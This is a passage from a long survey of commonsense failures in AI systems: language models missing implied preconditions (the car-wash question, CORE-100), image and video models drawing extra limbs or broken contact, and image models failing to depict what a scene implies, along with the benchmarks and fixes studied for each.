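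With no system prompt, the model never gave the correct answer, "drive". It did in 17 of 20 runs when the prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, a format from job interview advice known as STAR. When the prompt instead gave facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly only 6 times. Jo attributes STAR's success to the line about the task. That line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the 3 wrong ones.

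Jo then tested STAR in a more realistic setting in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). With a short STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs. When Jo placed the same STAR instructions inside the 60-line system prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

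Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer first and reason afterwards. This fits one reply from a separate trial, which opened with "Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But the model mentioned the precondition only seven times in the 40 counted runs, so it usually seems to have missed the problem. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of answering first, because the two prompts differed in length and only the long one asked the model to play a job candidate. Jo didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score was due to STAR.

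Li and colleagues were less successful with prompts. They tested three prompts on four models, using the CORE-100 pairs. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement in selectivity, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's score from breaking down the goal. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's under-activation almost unchanged and raised its over-activation by 5 points.

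A fourth prompt, outside the planned comparisons, told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's rate of unnecessarily choosing the cautious option rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions with an active precondition barely changed, so a benchmark with only those questions would not have shown this harm.

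The disagreement with Jo comes partly from what each experiment could detect. The answer to Jo's question is always "drive", so a prompt that makes a model generally favour driving scores as well as one that makes it think about the car. Without a gift-card version, it is impossible to tell which effect STAR had. The lines about the task suggest that it at least partly made the model think about the car.

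That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts in CORE-100 didn't help much with active preconditions either. GPT-5.4 was missing more than half of the presence preconditions, so it had room to improve, but none of the three prompts raised its *p*_A by even one point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may respond better to such prompts than GPT-5.4 does, or STAR may work better because it makes the model write down the task as a separate step. Running STAR on the CORE-100 pairs would help settle this.

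Stating the precondition in the question was more dependable. Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" to some questions, and an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch, to others. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with the relevant clause. Models that rarely missed a precondition gained little. The drawback of this remedy is that a user who knows which precondition the model will miss probably doesn't need its advice.

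### Plans that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) seems to show that prompts help a great deal. Its 1,145 requests each contain an impossible plan and a lot of numbers. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a student wants to start studying the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that is already over. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not go on to do the calculation.

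Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 55%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 46%. Eight models scored below 30%. Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers, which fits the earlier finding that a conspicuous distance can outweigh the need for the car. Wu and colleagues call this salience bias.

These scores are much worse than those on CORE-100. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, passed only 14% of the time on this test. But Wu and colleagues kept requests that strong models had failed and rewrote those where the models noticed the problem, so the scores don't indicate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The marking is also stricter. In a third of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed the problem but carried on regardless, which can't happen when a model only chooses between two options.

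Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem and carried on anyway, and asked those models directly whether the impossible part was feasible. The models answered correctly at least 90% of the time, which is hardly surprising because they had already mentioned the problem. Cases in which a model never mentioned the problem would test this claim better, but the researchers did not ask the direct question in those cases.

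They also tried three prompts on two models. The best prompt told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. The other two raised scores by 18 to 22 points.

These gains are much larger than any in CORE-100, but they have the same weakness as Jo's. Every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a prompt that made a model quicker to object to anything would also raise its score. Replacing the funnel with a bucket would make the request about sand feasible, and a model that still refused to work out the number of trips would be over-activating. Without feasible versions like this, we can't say how much of the 31-point gain comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to object.

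### Is it a trick question?

Some people blamed the person asking. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, wondered what anyone hoped to achieve by making a model give an unwanted answer.

Grice's reasoning partly supports this objection. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive implies that both are real possibilities, and a cooperative listener may look for a situation in which they are. As Jo points out, the question doesn't specify where the car is. If it were already at the car wash, walking would be the sensible answer, and Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in Wunderlich's test to walk there and then drive the car through the wash would be good advice.

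The results from the paired questions count against this objection. Both versions of a pair offer the same two options in the same words, so both imply a real choice. People who saw only one version still picked the cautious option 96% of the time when the precondition applied and 10% when it didn't, so the wording evidently didn't stop them from noticing the precondition. The objection also can't explain over-activation, because a question about a lamp that anyone could carry contains no trick.

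This reply is weaker for the original question. Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which their raters largely agreed, and they rejected a candidate with the same identifier as HOB's car wash question. It failed checks that covered the raters' agreement and confidence and how natural the text sounded. CORE-100 is therefore good evidence that models miss preconditions in clear questions, but it doesn't establish that the viral question was clear.

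### Newer models

On 3 May 2026, Horrocks recorded 51 new runs of the car wash question in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, using consumer chat apps and placing the car wash 100 feet away. The answer was right in 30 runs and wrong in 21. Danilevsky was therefore too optimistic in saying that the question no longer works as a test because it has been on Reddit and models have learned it.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 passed with their "thinking" setting on, which makes them reason before answering. With it off, all three gave the same wrong answer, word for word. These results support the view of Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, that the failures typically come from small models or from models with thinking off. But GPT-5.4 failed with thinking on or off, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, while a smaller Qwen model passed in both of its modes.

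Each result in *The Carwash Test* is the first answer in a new chat, according to its methodology page. One run can easily mislead, as the change in Sonar's answer showed.

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. If one of them now answers "drive", the car wash question may have been in its training data. Asking it about a trip there to buy a gift card would be more informative.

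## Keeping bodies whole in images and video

When a model recommends walking to the car wash, its answer fails to account for the fact that the car has to be there. It is less clear what an image model's output fails to account for when it shows a diner with a third arm, or a hand on the table that belongs to nobody, because the model was trained on millions of pictures of people, nearly all with two arms.

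A model may draw a person with three arms because it failed to infer that there should be two, so its training and the prompt left three as a real possibility. Or it may have learned the pattern, but no step in how it makes a picture forces the arms to add up to two. A clearer prompt or more training pictures might fix the first problem, but probably not the second.

A diffusion model can draw hands wrong even when it has almost nothing to infer. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,050 photographs of hands, each showing exactly five fingers, and trained a diffusion model on them. The model took no prompt, so misread prompts can't explain its errors. Between 11% and 16% of its pictures still showed the wrong number of fingers, depending on the settings. The model may have learned what fingers look like without learning that there are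 always five, so the result doesn't rule out the first explanation, but it is a good reason to look at how a diffusion model builds a hand.

### A mosaic of patches

The most exact account comes from Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. They start from the odd fact that a perfect diffusion model would be useless. Let *z* be the noisy picture at some step of denoising. The ideal direction in which to change it is

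$$s_t(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} \sum_{x} (\alpha_t x - z)\, W_t(x \mid z).$$

The sum runs over the training pictures *x*, and α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise at that step. *W* is the probability that *z* is a noisy version of *x*. Each training picture pulls *z* towards a faded copy of itself, and the most likely ones pull hardest. As *z* approaches one of them, that picture becomes more likely and pulls harder, until *z* turns into an exact copy of it. A perfect model trained on Fu's photographs would never draw a hand with six fingers, because it could only copy the hands in those photographs.

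Real networks fall short of this ideal. The theory covers convolutional networks, which calculate the change to each pixel from a window of nearby pixels and apply the same calculation all over the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best that any network could do under those two restrictions. The formula hardly changes, but it now applies to each pixel *i* separately:

$$s_t(z)_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} \sum_{p} (\alpha_t p_0 - z_i)\, W_t(p \mid z_{\text{window around } i}).$$

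Here *p* is a patch from anywhere in any training picture, and *p*₀ is the pixel at its centre. Each part of the picture being generated now moves towards the training patch it most resembles, and distant parts can move towards patches from different pictures. The model produces new pictures by combining these patches into a mosaic.

Suppose the training set has only two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect model would produce only those two. With three-by-three-pixel windows, the formula also allows a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window.

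Kamb and Ganguli measured the windows in trained networks and found that they shrink during denoising, from wide at the start to less than about five pixels across late in the process. This shrinking causes the extra limbs. For example, a half-finished picture of a pair of trousers might have a faint smudge beside the two legs. A late window around the smudge contains only the smudge and some background, and the training patches most like it show the edge of a trouser leg, so the smudge sharpens into a leg. The other two legs are outside the window and don't affect the calculation. The finished trousers have three legs, even though every small piece of the picture could have come from a real pair.

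To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their equations and some trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They adjusted only the size of the window at each step. The median *r*², roughly the share of the variation between pixels that the equations predict, was between 0.89 and 0.96 on four collections of small pictures. The equations often made the same mistakes as a network, such as trousers with three legs or a top with three arms.

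That result is impressive, but the networks were small, the pictures were tiny and there were no prompts. Most current image models also have self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their equations unchanged to a network with self-attention, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula for a perfect model. In many cases the network seemed to have turned the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a network with one self-attention layer at the end. The extended theory predicts that attention makes local features agree across the whole picture, and the paper confirms this on a specially made dataset.

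Larger models may still work mostly from nearby information. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, kept making coherent pictures when its self-attention was limited to a window of 13 by 13 positions. But a window of that size covers much more of the picture in the network's coarser layers, and a coherent picture can still include a six-fingered hand.

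Researchers also disagree about why networks use such small windows. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the training pictures rather than the network's design. As the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, a simple formula based on how the pixels in a dataset vary together has much the same windows as a trained network. The windows are narrow for natural photographs and wide for faces all aligned in the same position.

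Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the data nor the window alone explains what a model draws. They trained several versions of a network on the same 1,000 faces. The version with the widest window mostly copied its training pictures, the standard version drew fairly realistic new faces, and the version with the narrowest window drew badly distorted ones. So developers can't simply widen the window to get rid of extra limbs, at least with so few pictures, because the network may start copying them.

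### Averaging between valid pictures

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) offers a rival explanation, called mode interpolation. Training data often form separate clusters with nothing in between. At the midpoint between two clusters, the ideal direction of denoising switches abruptly from one cluster to the other. A neural network learns a smoother version of that switch, so some samples end up between the clusters.

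Aithal and colleagues demonstrated this with single numbers. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and had it generate 100 million more. Some of these fell between the clusters, where the training data had none. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers landed in the wider gap.

The researchers then trained a model on pictures with up to three shapes: a triangle on the left, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but some of the generated ones did. Another model, trained on 5,000 pictures of hands, produced hands with extra or missing fingers.

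According to this account, a six-fingered hand is a blend of ordinary hands whose fingers are in different places. But the inference from numbers to hands is loose, because a plain average of two hands would have faint, overlapping fingers, and something would still have to make the faint fingers solid. The late, local steps in Kamb and Ganguli's theory could do that, so both accounts may be partly right.

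Aithal and colleagues also found a warning sign in the estimate of the finished picture that a diffusion model implicitly makes at each step. During the last steps, this estimate fluctuated more for the faulty samples. On the artificial datasets, a filter based on the fluctuations removed over 95% of the faulty samples and kept 96% of the good ones. It is safer to conclude that the calculation contains a trace of the error, which no step in ordinary sampling uses, than to conclude, as Aithal and colleagues do, that diffusion models "know" when they go wrong. The absence of such a step favours the second explanation, in which nothing enforces the constraint.

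### More steps, same fingers

If mode interpolation causes the errors, they should become rarer with more training data and more denoising steps. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of more steps on hands and on toy pictures of shapes like those above. They first excluded hands too blurred or deformed for anyone to count the fingers. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Steps | Shapes: wrong count | Hands: too poor to count | Hands: wrong count | Wrong count among countable hands |
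|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.5% | 18.1% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 10.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| 1,000 (different method) | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

Going from 25 to 100 steps reduced shape errors. The hands became clearer, but the share of clear hands with five fingers did not rise. Fu and colleagues describe this as an increase in counting errors. The total did rise, but mostly because more hands were clear enough to count. The 1,000-step run did better, but the number of steps may not be the reason, because that run also used the original, slower sampling method, which adds a little fresh noise at every step.

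The same trends appeared when Fu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 for pictures of hands. They also found that a standard measure of image quality, which compares generated pictures with real ones, did not reliably reflect the number of fingers. A developer who chose settings by that measure could easily get sharper hands with just as many extra fingers.

Changing what the model had to produce was more effective. Fu and colleagues trained a version that generated each hand together with a mask, a silhouette of the same hand. At 100 steps, the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers fell from 14.6% to 10.5%, and the share too poor to count fell from 10.6% to 2.3%. A silhouette is simpler than a photograph, so it is presumably easier for the model to get right, and the model has to keep the two consistent. However, the image-quality score got worse.

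### Telling the explanations apart

None of these results settles the matter. The results for hands at 25 to 100 steps count against mode interpolation, but the results for shapes match its predictions. The results for shapes also fit the locality theory, because a small window around one triangle can't show whether the picture has another triangle elsewhere.

A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could train models on simple figures that always have two legs, and move the legs closer together until both fit inside the late window. If locality causes the extra legs, they should become rare. In a second series, researchers could leave the legs where they are and add training pictures of the poses in between, so that no gaps remain between clusters. This should make extra legs rare if mode interpolation is the cause.

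Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) offer a third account in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. They generated 128 hands, had people label the faulty ones, and estimated in how many independent ways the model could slightly vary each picture. This number tended to be higher for faulty hands, and it identified them better than the fluctuations Aithal and colleagues used. They infer that the model treats the number of fingers as something that can vary, much as the angle of a hand can. They also built a correction that steers the last steps of generation away from such pictures, and it reduced faulty hands more than the other methods they tried.

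If they are right, the first explanation is partly true, because a model that treats the number of fingers as adjustable has not fully learned the constraint. But the model failed to learn it from pictures rather than misunderstanding the request. None of the three accounts gives much reason to expect that adding "five fingers on each hand" to a prompt will help.

### When people touch

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MPIE-Bench*, write that current models make convincing pictures of a single person "with ease". Gross errors such as a third arm, a missing leg or a detached hand have evidently become rare in simple pictures of one person, though the paper gives no failure rate for them. But when people embrace, carry or wrestle each other, limbs fuse, extra hands appear where the bodies meet, and one body may pass through another.

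MPIE-Bench consists of 2,500 editing tasks taken from videos of real people. In each task, an image editor gets pictures of people standing apart and an instruction to show them in contact, for example hugging. In July 2026, Lin and colleagues ran ten image editors on all the tasks. To score a result, a program fits a three-dimensional body model to each person in the picture. The anatomy score, from 0 to 1, depends on whether complete bodies account for everything in the picture that looks human.

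One of the anatomy score's four parts, "floating parts", covers leftover pieces that belong to no body, such as the detached hand on the dinner table. The program marks everything that looks like a person, removes the area that the fitted bodies cover, and counts the separate pieces that remain. This part makes up only a fifth of the score, and it doesn't drop to zero until there are three loose pieces or they cover enough of the area. A picture with one small floating hand could therefore lose as little as 0.07 points and score 0.93, though most people would call it wrong.

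Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image had the highest average anatomy score, 0.65, and the lowest was 0.54. Lin and colleagues used a vision-language model to score the same pictures against a checklist. On that measure, Gemini scored 0.95 and the other two commercial editors scored 0.95 and 0.96, but the seven open editors ranged from 0.56 to 0.89.

The 0.65 is an average of partial scores, not the share of pictures that were sound, and it depends on technical choices. When Lin and colleagues resized all the pictures to the same dimensions, Gemini's score rose to 0.71 and an open editor, FireRed, overtook it with 0.74. The program also picks out people by brightness and colour, so loose clothing can look like a leftover limb, although the scoring partly allows for this.

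On 170 difficult pictures, the program's answers to the five questions about anatomy correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.18 to 0.33 for the vision-language model. Neither is reliable for judging a single picture. A more direct figure is that 55% of another set of 220 difficult pictures of people in contact had at least one visible error in the bodies or the way they touched.

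### Training on damaged pictures

Developers can also train a model on anatomy. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues started with generated pictures of people that human annotators had found anatomically sound. They made a damaged copy of each, either by redrawing one region with a deliberate error or by distorting the skeleton that guided the pose. They checked about 25,000 pairs by hand and kept just over 10,000. They then used preference training to teach the model to favor the sound version over the damaged one, with extra weight on the damaged region.

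HAF-Bench, a set of 500 prompts written to measure the effect, has 100 prompts in each of five categories: basic anatomy, meaningful hand gestures, contact between parts of the same body, handling objects, and full-body poses. Gemini 3 Pro marked a picture as a failure if it found any anatomical error. Its judgments matched people's in 82% of cases.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
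| FLUX.1-dev | 41.7% | 28.9% |
| SDXL | 87.3% | 76.4% |

The base models, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, date from 2023 and 2024, so these failure rates don't show how often current products fail. Many of the prompts also ask for difficult poses. Human raters confirmed that errors fell in both models.

The results depended heavily on how the pictures in each pair differed. Ordinary preference pairs, in which two separately generated pictures differ in many ways, barely changed the failure rate for FLUX.1-dev, which went from 41.7% to 41.5%. Using damaged copies instead, with the same training method and the same number of pairs, lowered it to 29.3%. In an ordinary pair, one picture may win because of its lighting or composition, so the model gets little information about hands. This may be why general preference training, which is effective at building popular formats into language models, has not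 taught image models to draw fingers reliably.

Even after this training, more than a quarter of FLUX.1-dev's pictures failed. The training makes well-formed bodies more likely but adds no step to check them.

### Bodies that move

In a video, a body has to stay whole from one frame to the next, and a hand that picks up a cup has to keep hold of it. *HumanScore* (2026) measures some of this automatically by checking for duplicate limbs, changing proportions, impossible joint angles and implausible movement. It has to reconstruct each body from a single camera view, so some of the errors it reports may come from the reconstruction rather than the video.

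*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators instead. It gave five video models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, the first frame of a real video and a description of what happens in it. Some of the real videos were first-person kitchen recordings of people cutting, pouring, kneading or picking things up. Two annotators with science or engineering degrees looked for physical errors in each generated clip, and a third settled their disagreements. The errors included failed contact between objects, objects passing through each other, and objects vanishing or appearing from nowhere.

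The annotators found at least one error in 93.5% of the first-person clips and 83.3% of the third-person ones. In the kitchen clips, the most common problems were breaks in continuity and objects that failed to persist. Wan 2.2, an open model, did best on these clips, with errors in 83.5% of them.

These figures are not rates of broken bodies, because Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which the physics is easy to see, and many of the third-person clips are about things like melting ice. Annotators looking for errors will also find some that a casual viewer would miss. To check this, Zhang and colleagues showed 16 untrained people a mixture of real clips and generated clips with clear errors. These viewers called real first-person clips realistic more often than generated ones, by 48 to 62 percentage points depending on the video model. The best of the ten AI models that judged the same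 kind of mixture had a difference of only 10 points.

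## Drawing what a scene implies

A hand with six fingers is wrong in almost any picture, but whether a glowing lightbulb is wrong depends on the scene. If the prompt is "a lightbulb without electricity", the bulb should be dark. No single word in the prompt means "dark", so the darkness has to be inferred from the situation that the words describe together.

A model that draws a glowing bulb has therefore failed at composition, the step that combines the meanings of separate words into the meaning of the whole. A model that treats a prompt as a list of ingredients can draw each one correctly and still get the scene wrong. Asked for a pen in a glass of water, it may draw all three convincingly but leave the pen straight, when a real one would look bent at the surface. Asked for someone cutting vegetables, it has to add a knife that the prompt doesn't mention. The pen is a better example than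 the bulb because models often ignore words like "without", and that alone would produce a glowing bulb.

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) had people judge five open image models on 27 kinds of difficult prompts, with 25 to 30 prompts of each kind. The best model, Flux, gave objects the specified colours 93% of the time, but it succeeded on only 45% of the prompts about cause and effect and 43% of those about physics.

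Reporting bias in captions may be part of the reason. Han, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words and Pixels*, point out that a caption such as "a wet umbrella on the floor" doesn't describe the resulting puddle.

### A test made of pairs

Fu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense-T2I Challenge*, wrote 150 pairs of prompts, such as "a lightbulb without electricity" and "a lightbulb with electricity". They took ideas from GPT-4 and rewrote them by hand so that no prompt gave away the expected result. Each prompt has a short description of the correct picture ("The lightbulb is unlit"), and a model scores only if both pictures in a pair match their descriptions. Scoring in pairs, like the paired questions about carrying a couch or a lamp, stops a model from doing well by drawing every bulb dark.

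Two of the researchers judged the pictures. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 got 48.9% of the pairs right and Stable Diffusion XL 24.9%. By default, DALL-E 3 sent each prompt to a GPT model for rewriting. When the researchers told it to use the prompts as written, its score fell to 34.0%.

Hayes and colleagues object that many of these prompts are too short to have a definite outcome. "A sundae left alone for several hours" is supposed to show melted ice cream, but the prompt doesn't say that the sundae is outdoors on a hot day. That is too strict, since ice cream also melts indoors and few people would imagine a sundae left in a freezer. The objection is stronger for the 30% of examples that concern human practices. For "a man at a wedding", the expected picture shows him in a suit and looking cheerful, which is typical of weddings in some places rather than a consequence of the situation. Fu and colleagues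 dropped any prompt for which they expected the described result in fewer than seven out of ten pictures, but they relied on their own estimates.

### Judging pictures by checklist

Later benchmarks are larger and score each picture on many small checks. Han and colleagues built one called PicWorld, with 1,100 prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated from templates and people then filtered. One prompt is for a picture of a cork and an iron nail in a bucket of water. The picture should show the cork floating and the nail sunk.

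A vision-language model judges the picture in four steps. It lists what must be visible and how important each item is, turns the list into questions, answers them from the picture, and works out three scores from 0 to 10. *S*₁ is for including the things the prompt names, *S*₂ for physical and logical realism, and *S*₃ for fine detail. The total is

$$S = 0.25\,S_1 + 0.5\,S_2 + 0.25\,S_3.$$

If the picture fails a realism check of the highest importance, *S*₂ drops to 1. If the cork, the nail and the bucket are all present but the nail is floating, *S*₁ is 10 and *S*₂ is 1, so the total is between 3 and 5.5, depending on the quality of the detail. The best of 17 models, Seedream 4.0, averaged 6.46, followed by Google's Nano Banana with 6.35 and DALL-E 3 with 5.82. A picture can earn more than half the marks while getting the one implied fact wrong, so these averages do not mean that about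 60% of the pictures were right.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, compare content that a prompt states with content that it only implies. Three language models wrote the 1,080 prompts in their benchmark, T2I-CoReBench, and people checked them. One prompt has a fist squeezing a ripe tomato, which implies that juice should burst out. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers an average of 12.5 yes-or-no questions about each picture, and the score is the percentage of "yes" answers.

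In results from early 2026, Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best overall score, with 89.7 on prompts that test stated content and 82.7 on prompts that require inference. The gap was much wider for the open model Qwen-Image-2512, which scored 83.7 and 51.7. On prompts about unstated common sense, Nano Banana Pro scored 77.0, just behind GPT-Image-1.5 at 77.5. The benchmark's prompts average 170 tokens, so these scores are weak evidence of how models handle a request as short as "a family eating dinner".

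Long checklists can also require too much. *WorldGenBench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write prompts about 244 countries and regions and six fields of science, with roughly ten checks per prompt, and people reviewed them. One prompt describes a farmer in Afghanistan's Bamiyan Valley in late 2001, looking at what remains of the Great Buddha. It is fair to check for an empty, blasted niche, because the Taliban had destroyed the statue that year. But the checklist also requires terraces with stone edging in the local style, and few people who typed the prompt would miss them.

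GPT-4o, which was also the judge, scored highest of the 24 models, with 24.5% on the humanities prompts and 19.6% on the science prompts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the science pictures instead, GPT-4o's score rose to 33.1%. All 24 models are now old, and the scores are low partly because the lists contain so much specialist detail.

### Expanding one prompt

None of these scores shows whether a model failed to work out what the scene implied or failed to draw it. Prompt expansion can help to separate the two. For "a pen in a glass of water", it works like this:

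1. The program sends the user's prompt to a language model, with instructions to describe the picture in detail and keep everything the user asked for.
2. The language model writes a longer prompt. It might write: "A blue ballpoint pen leans in a clear glass of water on a wooden table. At the waterline the pen appears to bend sharply. Soft morning light comes from the left."
3. The image model receives the longer prompt in place of the original and draws it.

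The original prompt only implied the bend, but the expanded prompt states it, so the image model no longer has to infer it. If the image is still wrong, anyone who can read the expanded prompt can tell whether the error came from the expansion or from the image model.

| Expanded prompt | Picture | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States the bend | Straight pen | Drawing |
| Omits the bend | Straight pen | Inference, and perhaps drawing too |
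| States the bend | Bent pen | Nothing |
| Omits the bend | Bent pen | Nothing, because the image model supplied the bend itself |

Suppose a language model mentions the bend in 80 of 100 expanded prompts. The image model draws it in 40 of those 80 pictures and in 2 of the other 20. Of the 58 failures, 40 are drawing failures and 18 involve a failure of inference. A better language model could help with the 18 but not the 40. To find out whether the 18 also involve a drawing failure, a researcher would have to add the bend to those prompts by hand and generate the images again.

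The expansion has to describe something visible. "The water refracts the light" contains the right inference, but an image model may not connect it with any particular shape. Han and colleagues apply the same rule to their checklists, which call for rounded edges and a puddle around the ice cubes rather than "melting ice".

### Inference or drawing?

Image models sometimes fail to work out what a scene implies, and sometimes fail to draw it. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rewrite their inference prompts and gave the rewritten prompts to four image models. Qwen-Image's average score rose from 49.3 to 72.7, with a gain of 44 points on logic puzzles but only 10 on common sense. The gain on logic puzzles suggests that the model could draw the answers but could not work them out.

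Some failures remained even when the rewritten prompt stated the answer. One prompt implied that a car's wheels should be square. The rewritten version said so explicitly, but the model still drew them round, so it clearly failed at drawing rather than at inferring the shape. Li and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the model associates car wheels with circles.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, ran a similar experiment with a stricter test. A language model proposed prompts for 240 pieces of knowledge, such as how a convex lens bends parallel rays of light. Another model filtered the prompts, and then people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a list of questions about each picture, and the picture passed only if every required answer was right. Nano Banana 2 ranked first of ten models. Midjourney V7, which is known for attractive pictures, was among the weakest.

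Yu and colleagues then rewrote 240 of the prompts as direct visual instructions that included the missing facts. The share of pictures that passed rose from 27% to 41% overall. It rose from 33% to 67% for prompts that relied on recalling an unstated fact, and from 13% to 26% for those that required reasoning. About three quarters of the pictures in the reasoning group therefore still failed even when the prompt supplied the relevant facts.

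Some of those may not be failures of drawing. Yu and colleagues warn that rewriting a prompt also changes how many instructions the model has to follow, so the experiment doesn't separate the causes cleanly. They propose pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they state the fact. Checking each rewritten prompt before drawing it would also help, since a picture based on a wrong or vague rewrite isn't evidence about the image model's ability to draw.

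### Checking the picture

Expansion changes only the text, and nothing in it makes the image model obey. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that works from the finished picture. For the pen, GPT-4o would write a question such as "Does the pen look bent at the surface of the water?" A vision-language model looks at a generated picture and gives a probability for the answer "yes". The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

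$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{yes} \mid \text{picture}, \text{question}).$$

If the probability of "yes" is 5%, the loss is about 3.0, and if it is 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The program works backwards through the vision-language model to find which changes to the picture would make "yes" more likely, then adjusts the image model so that its next pictures change in that direction. The vision-language model stays the same.

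The researchers tested this on the prompts from Commonsense-T2I with two versions of Flux, using GPT-4o to judge the results.

| Prompt and training | Flux Schnell | Flux Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Original prompt, trained by checking | 44.5% | 41.5% |
| Expanded prompt | 50.7% | 44.2% |
| Expanded prompt, trained by checking | 62.0% | 58.2% |

The improvement of at least 11% that the paper reports for checking over prompt expansion comes from using both together (50.7% to 62.0% for Flux Schnell). Checking alone did slightly worse than expansion alone with both models, but the gain from combining them shows that each corrects some failures that the other leaves.

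Some of the paper's examples show why. In two of them, the expansion missed the implied property. Checking can help here because a question directs the language model to one fact. GPT-4o wrote both the expansions and the questions, and it did better when it was told to write questions about what would make the picture correct than when it was told to add detail. In two other examples, the expansion stated the property but the picture still lacked it. Checking can help here too because the verdict depends on what the picture shows, so a straight pen gets a bad verdict even if the prompt clearly described a bent one.

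A simpler way to use a checker is to keep generating pictures until one passes, as Hayes and colleagues suggest. If 30% of pictures are right and the checker makes no mistakes, five attempts will include a right one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If only one picture in a thousand is right, five attempts will almost always fail. Training can still work then, because wrong pictures also indicate how to improve the model.

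The drawback is that the image model has to train separately for each prompt and question, which takes up to three minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The method is therefore closer to correcting one picture than to teaching the model optics.

Any such method also depends on how accurate the checker is. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 94.5% of individual questions but caught only 80% of the errors people had marked. One question was whether a bride had her back to a group of women. In the picture she had her back to the viewer, and the women stood in the background, facing her. Gemini treated the viewer as part of the scene and passed the picture.

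Models may be especially poor at checking their own work. Nano Banana Pro reasons while it generates, then compares its picture with the prompt. According to *Banana100* (2026), which covers long chains of repeated edits with that model, it occasionally detects a mismatch and tries again, but it usually approves the picture with full confidence, even when the picture doesn't match the prompt at all.

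### Models that reason before they draw

Many newer systems do some of the inference themselves. The open model BAGEL has an optional thinking mode in which it reasons about the prompt and rewrites it before drawing. This mode raised its inference score on T2I-CoReBench from 34.1 to 41.9 and its overall score on PicWorld from 4.71 to 5.15. The PicWorld gain was larger for melting, freezing and other changes of state.

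Rewriting prompts also helps stronger models less. The o3 rewrites raised Qwen-Image's average by 23 points but Nano Banana's by fewer than 5. Li and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana already does much of the necessary reasoning. Han and colleagues suspect that commercial services do well partly because a language model rewrites prompts before the image model receives them. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart.

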